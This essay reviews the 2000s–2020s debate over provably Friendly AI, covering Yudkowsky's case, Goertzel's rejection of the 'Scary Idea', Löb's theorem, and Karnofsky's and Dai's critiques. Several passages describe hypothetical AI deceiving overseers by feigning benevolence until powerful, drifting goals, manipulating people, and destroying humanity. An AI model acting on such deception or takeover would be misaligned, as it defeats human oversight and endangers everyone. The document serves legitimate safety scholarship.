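# Early critiques of provably Friendly AI: Goertzel's "Scary Idea" and Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

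## What did the Singularity Institute want to prove, and why?

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose goals are, and stay, good for humanity. An AGI is a machine that can reason and plan across all the domains humans can. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American theorist, developed the idea at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded in 2000. The institute used the initials SIAI and later SI, and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Through the 2000s, its researchers argued that an AGI able to improve its own program would probably destroy humanity unless its builders had first shown with mathematical rigour that its goals would stay good for humanity.

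Several people who took AGI seriously thought this was wrong. Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer, named it the "Scary Idea" in 2010 and rejected it. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that even a design with a checked proof would most likely end badly, and that the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI. Both were responding to an argument Yudkowsky had developed over a decade.

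### Friendly AI from 2001

Yudkowsky (2001) gave the first long statement of the idea in the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He defined Friendly AI by its behaviour, as AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. Because such systems might quickly surpass human intelligence, he ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. Goertzel, then chief technology officer of Webmind, endorsed the text in its opening pages as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

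Yudkowsky came to think that he had still not been frightened enough. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalled realizing in late 2002 that the AI designs he had proposed in 1997, to the extent that they were coherent enough to do anything, would have ended in catastrophe. He resolved not to proceed until he positively knew it was safe, and six years later he had still not begun to write AGI code. In 2006 he drafted a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He announced it as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked people to link to it instead of the 2001 text.

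### The steps of the case

The case starts from the claim that a mind can have almost any goal. Yudkowsky (2006) pictured a map of all possible minds on which the whole human species fills one tiny circle, and wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. People predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, so they wrongly expect machines to show human decency or resentment. In the formal version, an agent has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and the agent tries to make that number as high as possible. The number could depend on how many paperclips exist just as well as on how many people are happy.

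Such an AI could be dangerous without malice. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that human survival takes energy and materials, and a superintelligent machine might find uses for them that served its goals better than keeping people alive.

A wide range of possible goals does not by itself show that an AI would end up with a bad one, because its builders choose the goal. The institute argued that they would choose badly because human values are far more complicated than people realize, and a short instruction leaves most of them out. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gave the example of an AI trained to make humans smile, which might acquire a utility function best satisfied by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A longer list of principles could still preserve the moral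 errors of its time. Yudkowsky and his co-authors noted in 2010 that an AI with the explicit moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

Yudkowsky proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) instead of a list. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and it would act where those extrapolated wishes agreed. Where people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it would leave the matter open, call a programmer or shut itself down.

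Even if the builders gave an AGI the right goals, those goals could change, because an AGI that can program can rewrite its own program, including the parts that hold its goals. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave a reason to expect the goals to stay the same. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he does not want people to die. Most utility functions should be stable in the same way, provided the AI correctly foresees what each change will do to it. Yudkowsky thought that an AI built on shallow insight would fail to foresee this. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he described what he took to be the default course. The AI improves itself haphazardly and its values drift until it becomes clever enough to guarantee its further improvements. Its values then become permanently fixed, wherever they have drifted to.

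The last step of the case is that people might have no time to correct a drifting AI because of a hard takeoff, a rise from roughly human to vastly superhuman intelligence too fast for them to intervene. The 2010 paper conceded that the easiest improvements come first and that returns may then diminish. It still predicted a high rate of improvement, because an AI that does AI research speeds up that research, and by then there may be a glut of hardware on which to run many fast copies. In his 2008 list, Yudkowsky calculated that a two-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. He considered this range narrow, so he thought any takeoff would probably look fast to a human. He added that the argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years.

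The economist Robin Hanson disputed much of this in an exchange with Yudkowsky that the institute later published as a book. He remarked that if the AI were visible one year into a two-year takeoff, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that a project could keep a secret for two years.

Engineers usually make things safe by building them, watching them fail and repairing them. A hard takeoff leaves no chance for repair, and the institute's writers thought testing beforehand would help little, since an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that he would be "pretty relaxed" if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and no penalty for guessing wrong.

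Caution can also put a group behind its competitors. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, told Yudkowsky in 2008 that a small group solving a harder version of the problem with fewer methods was unlikely to finish first, and that the first powerful AGI was probably the one that mattered. He preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one whose builders had never considered safety. Yudkowsky replied that being short of time does not make the problem easier.

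### What the proof was meant to cover

The institute wanted to prove what an AI would be trying to do, given its knowledge, not that the world would be safe. Yudkowsky and his co-authors illustrated the difference in 2010 with the chess computer Deep Blue. No one could have established by inspecting the machine that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might have shown that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the guarantee applies to the AI's internal criterion for choosing actions, and that it should survive a billion self-modifications in a row.

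They put the boundary there because a computer chip is almost perfectly deterministic, unlike the outside world. An agent can respond to a failed tactic by updating its picture of the world and trying again, but if its goals change, it will no longer be trying to achieve the original ones.

In outline, such a proof works by induction. Call the starting program P₀ and its criterion for choosing actions U. The builders first prove that P₀ chooses by U and follows an approved procedure for changing itself. They then prove that any program that does both will produce only successors that do both. Every later version therefore chooses by U. The institute could point to a theoretical model close to this, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which makes provably optimal improvements to itself under certain assumptions.

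Yudkowsky argued in the 2006 chapter that computer science does not rule this out. No general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do, but engineers can choose designs they understand, which is how they build chips that multiply reliably. Similarly, a civil engineer needs one bridge that will carry thirty tons, not a theory of every possible heap of steel.

The proof would not show whether U was worth preserving. In 2004 Yudkowsky called the technical problem of keeping a goal fixed under self-modification "relatively straightforward" from a theoretical standpoint. He thought the hard part was designing a framework for a fixed goal that would not automatically wipe out the human species. His list of ways to cause extinction included an AI that flawlessly preserves its goal when that goal does not do what the programmer thinks it does.

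Eight years later, Yudkowsky (2012) repeated the point to Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, writing that an AI whose self-modification is provably stable "might work", while "doom is guaranteed" for anyone who tries to manage with no proofs at all. He added that safety depends mostly on proving the right thing, because the vast majority of provably stable goals that look plausible at first glance would also kill everyone. His claim about proven designs is modest, but his claim about unproven ones is extreme and needs its own argument.

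### The argument from compounding failure

Yudkowsky gave that argument in January 2013, in a comment on *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a post by Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala, who wanted the institute to work on imperfect safety measures alongside its theory. He wrote that if each self-modification has a separate chance of warping the AI's goals, failure is almost certain over a billion modifications. Friendly AI research was therefore looking for methods that do not add a new risk with each modification.

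Let p be the probability that a single change corrupts the goals, and let N be the number of changes. The goals survive one change with probability 1 − p and, if the risks are independent, survive all of them with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one corruption is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table gives this chance for a billion changes and for a million, the number in the institute's 2010 paper.

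| Risk per change (p) | Chance of corruption in a million changes | Chance of corruption in a billion changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 63% | almost exactly 100% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 1% | over 99.99% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

The chance that the AI eventually goes wrong depends on the product of p and N, so a small enough independent risk per change stays small even over a billion changes. At a risk of one in a hundred million per change, the AI is almost certain to go wrong, and at one in a trillion it is almost certain not to. The argument does show that a reliability that would be superb in any ordinary machine may be far too low here. Whether it is too low depends on p and N, which nobody had measured, and on three assumptions.

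One assumption is that the errors are independent. Commenters on the post objected that flaws in a program aren't, because a flaw is either there or it isn't. A design might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a fault that ruins the goals at the first change, and otherwise have no faults. Its total risk is then 0.1%, whether it makes ten changes or a billion. If the same risk arose afresh with each change, a few thousand changes would make corruption nearly certain. Yudkowsky was aware of this distinction, since the purpose of his method was to remove the risk that arises with each change. But he would need to show that every method short of proof leaves such a risk in place, and his comment made the more personal claim that he had to do certain things because he had not yet thought of any way to avoid them.

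The formula also leaves out repair. One commenter saw no reason to think a bug would go unnoticed through a billion revisions. If each change corrupts sound goals with probability 10⁻⁸ and each later change restores corrupted ones with probability 1%, then in the long run the goals are wrong only about one-millionth of the time. Someone replied that the bug may be in the code that looks for bugs. The argument from Gandhi's pill applies to repair too, since an AI with corrupted goals has the same reason to protect them as it had to protect the originals. People, or some uncorrupted part of the system, would then have to make the repair before the takeoff had gone too far.

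Finally, the formula holds p constant, although an AI that grows more capable might also grow more careful. Suppose that the kth change fails with probability 0.1/2^k, which is 5% for the first change, 2.5% for the second, and keeps halving. The risks add up to 10% over an unlimited number of changes, and the chance that the goals survive them all is about 90%. But the risk has to fall quickly enough. If the kth change fails with probability 0.1/k, the risk still shrinks towards zero, but the sum grows without limit, and the chance of surviving a billion changes is only about 12%. In Yudkowsky's default story from 2008, p falls because the AI eventually learns to guarantee its improvements. The dangerous changes in that story are the early ones, and there may be far fewer than a billion of them. The commenter who raised the possibility of a shrinking risk cautioned that an AI could equally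 well accept a small constant risk at every step to save computing power, and that something would have to give it the disposition to do better.

A proof is one way of making p small. A program that checks each step of a proof correctly can check ten billion steps as reliably as ten, so the guarantee need not weaken over a long series of changes. Other candidates are human review of each change, several independent safeguards, or a design that never lets the AI change its own goals. The critics and the institute mainly disagree about whether these alternatives could make p small enough, or keep N low enough, for a proof to be unnecessary.

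## Why did Ben Goertzel reject the "Scary Idea"?

Goertzel was trying to build the kind of machine the institute warned about. He led OpenCog, an open-source project that he hoped would grow into an AGI. The institute and his company, Novamente, jointly provided its first funding in 2008. Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the institute, although he said he never directed any of its research except OpenCog. The institute later decided the project was outside its focus, and he gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser.

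On 10 October 2010, Goertzel wrote on his blog that he believed he had a recipe for a human-level thinking machine. He bet that with $25 million and about 33 people, he could have an "AGI toddler" in five years, which he would then teach and study. Around that time, readers influenced by the Singularity Institute filled the comments under a post about his OpenCog project with warnings that building an AGI without a proof of friendliness was much the same as killing everyone. Some said they hoped the project would fail. He answered them on 29 October in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010).

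### The four premises

Goertzel defined the Scary Idea as the claim that working towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, but objected to "highly likely". He complained that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for the claim, so he put one together from what people around the institute had told him.

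Goertzel's version of the argument has four premises. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably drift into having little respect for them. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people could do little to stop it. Finally, a hard takeoff from an unproven design will very probably produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist. Goertzel accepted that the conclusion follows from these premises.

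Goertzel found the claim about random minds plausible but was not convinced, because he thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. He made a better objection in 2012, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, with Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director. He pointed out that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build one with a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, and raise it with care among people. The institute's case therefore has to rest on the claim that careful builders would also get the goals wrong.

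Goertzel doubted that human values are fragile, since they have changed throughout history, take many forms and still persist. A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site where many of the institute's supporters wrote, replied that the hard part is getting roughly human values into a machine at all. This seems right, because all the variation Goertzel had in mind occurred in human brains, so it is little evidence of how far a machine's values might depart from human ones.

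Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but would not estimate its probability. He considered it very unlikely before some system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He had no strong sense of how likely a takeoff was to end well or badly if the AI had not been proven Friendly, and he expected experiments with early systems to show what the outcome depends on.

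Goertzel's doubts are enough to reject the claim that extinction is "highly likely", but the risk could still be large. If a hard takeoff has a 50% chance of happening, and a hard takeoff by an AI not proven Friendly has a 50% chance of ending in extinction, the risk by this route alone is 25%.

### Why he thought a proof was infeasible

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AI to be Friendly. A mathematical proof applies to the world only under assumptions, and for a real computer these include assumptions about physics. Physicists have radically revised their theories before, so a proof that relied on current physics might lose its relevance at the next revision. He added that no proof could rule out aliens waiting to eat humanity once it reached an IQ of 333.

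These points are objections to a guarantee that the world will be safe. The institute wanted to prove only what the AI would be trying to do, and a threat such as hungry aliens would not change that.

Goertzel next argued that nobody knows how to turn "friendliness" into a mathematically precise goal. People understand their values mostly through habit, empathy and remembered experience, and he thought an AGI would best learn them by living among people, a process whose outcome is hard to guarantee. He dismissed Coherent Extrapolated Volition as "incredibly infeasible", though he thought it a great science-fiction idea. The institute agreed that choosing the goal was the hardest part of the problem, but concluded that builders should wait until they had a formal goal, while Goertzel concluded that they should go ahead without one.

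He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. He cited neuroscience and his own design work but gave no detailed argument. Unpredictable behaviour does not by itself rule out a proof about goals, as Deep Blue shows. In 2012 he extended the point to goals, telling Muehlhauser that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real system may run partly on implicit processes and drift away from the goals its builders wrote down. If so, a proof about the written goals would not establish what the system will do, but the possibility of drift is also a reason to worry about building such a system.

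### GOLEM

Goertzel did see a possible path to provably safe AGI in a design he named GOLEM. He had described a very similar design seven months before the essay, in Goertzel (2010), *"Chinese Parent Theorem"?* The title came from a friend's remark that a self-modifying AGI needs a traditional Chinese parent, who watches from outside and keeps nagging it about its original goals.

In this design the parent is a Goal Evaluator, outside the AI, that scores every possible future by how well it fulfils the goal. An Operating Program controls what the AI does. A Searcher looks for programs that might replace it, and a Predictor estimates which futures each candidate would lead to. A fixed Metaprogram then installs the candidate P with the highest expected score, which is the sum of Pr(W | P) × G(W) over all futures W, where Pr(W | P) is the predicted chance that P leads to W and G(W) is the Evaluator's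 score for W.

The AI can also replace its Searcher and Predictor. A hard-wired Tester checks how well each new Predictor would have forecast the events in a stored history.

The goal includes preserving this arrangement. If the Predictor predicts that a program will tamper with the Evaluator, the program therefore gets a low score and the Metaprogram rejects it. Goertzel conjectured that one could prove such an AI would keep its architecture and continue pursuing its goal, provided that the Evaluator works correctly and nobody interferes with the hardware. He posted the idea with only a partial proof.

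The argument also needs a good Predictor. A candidate that would tamper with the Evaluator could still be chosen if the Predictor fails to foresee the tampering. Testing the Predictor against the past is weak protection, because a rapidly improving AI will keep meeting new kinds of situations.

Goertzel thought the Evaluator posed the worst difficulty. As the world changes, the details of a goal may have to change to preserve its spirit, and what counts as its spirit is subjective. He concluded that keeping a formal goal fixed was probably not the really hard problem, at least for an AI with some limits on its self-modification. Yudkowsky had said much the same in 2004.

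By October he was calling GOLEM "horribly computationally inefficient". A thorough search of programs only 100 bits long would have to test 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, of them, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion per second. The design could use shortcuts instead, as Goertzel told a reader in March, but then it was unclear what assumptions would be needed to prove anything interesting. He still considered GOLEM closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the institute had made public.

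### Build, study, then decide

Goertzel expected no usable proof, so he proposed to learn about AGI ethics by experiment. Researchers would first build early systems such as artificial toddlers, robot maids and scientists' helpers. They would study how these systems behave ethically and how they think, and work towards a theory of both. Humanity would then decide together what to do next. It might go ahead with a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the human race and keep dangerous technologies in check.

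He recognized that anyone who believed the Scary Idea would reject this plan, because one of the early systems might take off during the study. The plan therefore depends on his view that a hard takeoff will not happen before an AI has obviously demonstrated human-level intelligence. He worried more about malicious people, who might misuse the early systems or rush to build a superhuman AI that did harm on its own.

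He also thought that people would die if AGI were delayed, because advanced AGI could cure diseases. He told those who accused him of risking a holocaust that anyone who held AGI back over speculative concerns was "killing my grandma".

### The replies

The institute published no formal answer. Michael Anissimov, a staff member, told Goertzel that he would write up a rigorous argument, but by March 2012 neither he nor Yudkowsky had done so. The replies on LessWrong, in the thread *Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), came largely from readers speaking for themselves. One participant, whom another addressed only as Michael, did invite a commenter to turn a remark into "a piece of SIAI literature". The remark was that people already fail to control political parties and companies that chase the wrong targets, and would do worse against something smarter.

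Several commenters agreed with Goertzel that no single document set out the case for the Scary Idea. When one asked for a link, another suggested Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter and *What I Think, If Not Why*, but admitted that the latter's title showed why it was not what Goertzel wanted. Three days after Goertzel's essay, *What I would like the SIAI to publish* asked the institute to state its probabilities and explain how it had reached them.

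Other readers defended the substance of the Scary Idea. One compared an AGI to ordinary software, in which untested parts nearly always contain bugs, and thought it close to insane to expect the part that keeps people alive to work the first time. Another reader objected that nobody had assumed the program must be free of bugs, since people could let it improve in controlled steps.

The longest exchange was about whether intelligence leads to empathy. One commenter argued that a sufficiently intelligent AGI would cooperate with people, because cooperation over a very long future is worth more than a quick gain. The economic theory of comparative advantage partly supports this, since it shows that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with others. The critics answered that the theory only compares trading with leaving the other party alone, and that an AGI able to turn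 people's atoms into something more productive would gain more by doing that than by trading. This is a strong reply to the argument from self-interest. It doesn't rule out that an AGI would simply care about people, though nobody in the exchange gave a reason to expect that it would.

Some readers looked for a compromise. One doubted that a complete proof was feasible, because nobody had proved anything about a system that complex and the proof might contain as many bugs as the program. This reader still wanted researchers to work toward one. Another suggested building AGIs of limited intelligence, not letting them improve themselves, and having them design a Friendly AI whose proof humans would check. Such a project might stay ahead of reckless competitors, while a project that built nothing until it had a proof could not.

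Goertzel wanted the institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition, and in the 2012 dialogue Muehlhauser gave him much of what he wanted. Goertzel recalled that Muehlhauser's colleague Anna Salamon had told Goertzel's students in 2010 that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he challenged her, he said, she retreated to saying that the risk was not zero. Muehlhauser replied that the idea was a common view at the institute but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He promised to write up whatever he still believed after formalising the arguments.

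Muehlhauser and Salamon claimed in a paper that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one could bring enormous benefits. Goertzel conceded that this was "almost obvious". He also said he would give up his work if someone showed him by rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity.

Goertzel and Muehlhauser still disagreed about whether a superintelligence could have an absurd goal, such as reshaping every molecule into Mickey Mouse. Goertzel thought that a system free to revise its goals through experience would be very unlikely to end up with a goal like this, which he called out of sync with the cosmos. Muehlhauser expected a machine that already had the goal to keep it, because changing the goal would not help achieve it. Goertzel admitted that he had no rigorous argument, and complained that the Singularity Institute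 had none either.

### Is "possible" enough?

When people asked Goertzel what would happen if the Scary Idea were true, his main reply was that showing something to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely. This is a fair answer to the commenters who told him his project would kill everyone, because they had made a claim about likelihood and needed to give an argument for it. Muehlhauser agreed that the institute had not published one.

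It is a much weaker reason to go ahead with an AGI, because a risk to everyone can be too high long before it is likely. His point about his grandmother allows a rough comparison. One LessWrong commenter noted that about 150,000 people die every day, which is 55 million a year, or 0.8% of the roughly seven billion people alive in 2010. Suppose AGI would prevent all these deaths from the day it arrived, and only the people then alive count. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points, and ten years' delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance by more than about eight. Counting future generations would lower these thresholds. Goertzel said he could not estimate the odds of a takeoff or of its ending well, so he could not say that the risk fell below them.

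The institute still had to show that waiting would reduce the risk. A LessWrong commenter warned that otherwise anyone could imagine a catastrophe, such as killer vacuum cleaners, and demand action because nobody could rule it out. Goertzel's argument against waiting was stronger than his argument about likelihood. He expected the race to continue whatever he did, and he doubted that anyone would ever find the proof. If he was right about both, a cautious builder who stopped would mostly let others get ahead.

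### His later views

In 2010, Goertzel named the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom among the well-informed people who did not accept the Scary Idea. He returned to the dispute after Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, however, Goertzel (2015) described Bostrom as believing that superintelligence would very probably lead to something like human extinction unless its makers met extremely particular conditions. Goertzel found nearly all of Bostrom's core ideas in Yudkowsky's earlier writing.

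Goertzel's main complaint had hardly changed. He wrote that Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued formally that the worst outcomes were possible, then discussed them informally as if they were likely. He also said they treated the dangers of one kind of AI, which maximises a reward, as dangers of AI in general. He preferred David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's theory of intelligence as a process of self-organisation in which a system and its surroundings develop together. Such a system might never fixate on a single goal such as making paperclips, but the theory gives no obvious reason why it would develop in ways that are good for people.

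He also agreed with Bostrom that the gap between human-level AGI and a world-transforming superintelligence would probably be short, significantly less than the 16 years the futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted. This is hard to reconcile with his own plan, which needs enough time for researchers to form a theory and for humanity to make a collective choice.

In May 2024 Goertzel responded to *Toward Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper by a researcher known as Davidad and his colleagues, with a post titled *Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept*. But he was still interested in the mathematics of stable goals. That December, in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) looked for a formally sound and practical way to let an AGI rewrite itself extensively while preserving certain critical properties.

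Goertzel responded to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, published on 1 October that year. He recalled that Yudkowsky had visited his company Webmind in 2000 to persuade its staff to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. Clark (2025), in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, approvingly quoted a passage from the response in which Goertzel repeated a distinction he had drawn in 2010. He granted that nobody can be certain AGI will not cause extinction, but he called the leap from there to "everybody dies" a "tremendous failure of imagination".

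Goertzel has also begun to make the kind of observation he called for in 2010. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, he described giving a self-modifying agent called Max a mathematical paper about honesty in highly intelligent agents. Max applied the paper to its own past behaviour and modified itself accordingly. However, this is one builder's account of a single agent, and an agent that had only learned to talk well about honesty might produce a similar conversation.

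## Could friendliness be proved, and would a proof be enough?

Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove that an AI would be Friendly, because our understanding of physics changes and real minds are messy. Other critics thought such a proof was mathematically impossible.

### Gödel's theorem

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, found the institute's planned proof of stable goals interesting but complained that the institute had published no details. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) objected that any such proof must belong to a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that in every consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, some true statements cannot be proved.

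The statement that an AI is friendly may be provable even though arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that some true statements about numbers can't be proved. For example, if a program starts at 0 and adds 2 forever, a short induction proves that its number will always be even: 0 is even, and adding 2 to an even number gives another even number. The institute had this kind of proof in mind, and it was free to look for a program on which the induction would work.

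Hibbard went further, using the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that people can outdo any machine based on a consistent formal system. Hibbard inferred that an AI with a formal proof about it would probably have to be based on the same system as the proof, and so would be less capable than a human. Penrose's argument is weak because a person can see that Gödel's unprovable statement is true only by assuming that the system is consistent, and a machine given that assumption can reach the same conclusion. Hibbard also confused the system people use to reason about an AI with the way the AI itself works. For example, engineers can prove that a lift controller never opens the doors between floors, even though the controller itself doesn't prove theorems.

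Shane Legg tried a different argument in a 2006 blog post called "Unprovability of Friendly AI". Roughly, he argued that proving an AI both powerful and safe would require proving that it was powerful, which incompleteness rules out. His sketch turned out to be unsound. Even a sound version would not have ruled out proving the conditional statement that if the AI is powerful, then it is safe.

Legg (2006) did prove a limit of this kind, in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, but it concerned programs that learn to predict sequences of bits. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor is the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of roughly n. Beyond some value of n, nobody can prove in a given formal system that any particular predictor is that powerful. If such proofs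 existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs, stop at the first one showing that a predictor had the required power, and print that predictor. The predictor's complexity would then be no greater than the length of the short program, which contradicts the requirement that it be roughly n. The theorem limits what people can prove about an AI's capability, but doesn't address what they can prove about its goals.

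### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A real difficulty close to the one Hibbard described arises when an AI has to approve a successor that reasons as strongly as it does.

Let T be a formal system, and write □P for "P has a proof in T". The statement □P → P means that if P has a proof in T, then P is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove this seemingly harmless statement only if it can also prove P.

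His argument uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L has a proof, then P".

1. Suppose L has a proof. Then T proves "if L has a proof, then P". T also proves that L has a proof, because it can check one. Together these give a proof of P.
2. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
3. If T also proves □P → P, it follows that T proves □L → P, which is just L.
4. L therefore has a proof, T can verify this, and P follows.

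If P is the statement that 0 = 1, a system that proved "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that its own proofs are reliable.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied this to an AI that rewrites itself. Their agent acts only when it can prove that an action serves its goal. Suppose it is considering a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system T. The agent cannot work out every choice the successor will make, so it must prove in general that whenever the successor proves an action good, the action is good. This means proving □P → P for every such claim P. By Löb's theorem, T can do this only if it already proves all those claims, including any false ones. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle.

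One repair is to give the parent a stronger system, T₁, which consists of T and the assumption that whatever T proves is true. An agent using T₁ can approve a successor using T, and an agent using T₂, built from T₁ in the same way, can approve one using T₁. But each generation's system is weaker than its parent's, so an agent that starts with T₁₀ can have only ten generations of approved successors.

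Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that "tile", meaning that each approves a successor much like itself, repeating the pattern like tiles on a floor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions they found. Each produces an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level set at the start. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered this a partial solution. They had only a crude extension to uncertain environments and no satisfactory rule for an agent that reasons with probabilities.

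Yudkowsky admitted that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work. He compared it to describing a machine that plays perfect chess with infinite computing power. Such a description is a long way from Deep Blue, but someone who cannot give it is confused about chess. One reader replied that there might be ten billion equally plausible models of a future AI, so a result about one of them was unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky answered that a first formal model lets researchers say exactly what it cannot do. This is a good reason to start with some model, but it does not show that the work will apply to the AI that people eventually build. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard pointed out that AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning.

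Probability also offered a way around the obstacle. In March 2013, a post called *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* announced a logic in which a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. The post cautioned that the obstacle would remain until someone had a computable version and had shown how a self-modifying agent would use it. That same year, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In 2024, *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* showed that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent reasons about itself, and presented two that avoid the obstacle.

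In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) built on Armstrong's observation with some basic tiling results, presented as mathematical sketches. In the simplest, the agent chooses a whole policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation, to maximize expected utility under its original beliefs. They assume that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, so every policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that behaves identically without it and scores just as well. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it might be indifferent.

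Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying, because an agent that makes all its choices at once never has to trust a later self whose decisions it cannot foresee. For an agent that chooses one action at a time, they also had to assume that the actions making up a good policy look good individually. They called this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and tried to replace it. They also wrote that such theorems are still far from offering significant practical advice. Löb's theorem no longer looks like a reason to think stable goals are impossible, but nobody has derived a design for a powerful AI from these results.

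### The lesson from cryptography

An AI could be unsafe even if its goals were proved stable. Wei Dai, who wrote the cryptography library Crypto++, worried that people would prove a design safe and then discover a mistake in the proof or in its definition of "safe". He said this happens often in cryptography, even after decades of work on proofs and definitions.

A typical security proof in cryptography shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is very hard. To prove this, cryptographers have to define what an attacker can see and do, and what counts as a break. Suppose the definition gives the attacker only the encrypted messages. A real attacker might also measure how long the computer takes to decrypt each one and work out the key from the timings. The scheme would then be insecure even though the theorem is true.

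Proofs can also be wrong. A cryptography research assistant, commenting on Fox and Sotala's 2013 post, recalled a theorem in a major peer-reviewed journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it. Checking every step by computer can largely remove this risk, but it does not establish that the theorem covers every way an attacker could get in.

Dai thought an AGI would be harder to prove safe than an encryption scheme, probably by a large margin. In *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012), he argued that researchers could not avoid the problem by working on security. An unfriendly AI might take control of a person with an argument that was extremely convincing but wrong. Distinguishing this kind of subversion from an honest change of mind requires referring to the person's goals. Dai concluded that fully solving security is not very different from solving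 Friendliness.

### Karnofsky's 90 per cent

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, quoted Dai's worry and said that it understated the risks. He imagined that the institute had built a vastly superhuman AGI and had a formal argument that its utility function was Friendly. The institute believed the argument was airtight, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. Karnofsky estimated that switching the AGI on would still carry a more than 90% chance of an outcome as bad as an unfriendly AI would bring.

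Karnofsky saw several ways for the plan to fail. The formal definition might not capture the values the programmers had in mind. Even if it captured them perfectly, the values themselves might be catastrophic in a way nobody had anticipated. Or the utility function might be fine but the AGI's model of the world flawed, perhaps in a way that appeared only after the AGI had substantially changed its surroundings. He also expected failures he had not thought of, and noted that by the institute's own arguments even a small error would probably be disastrous. His main intuition was that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and this one would risk the world on an untested theory.

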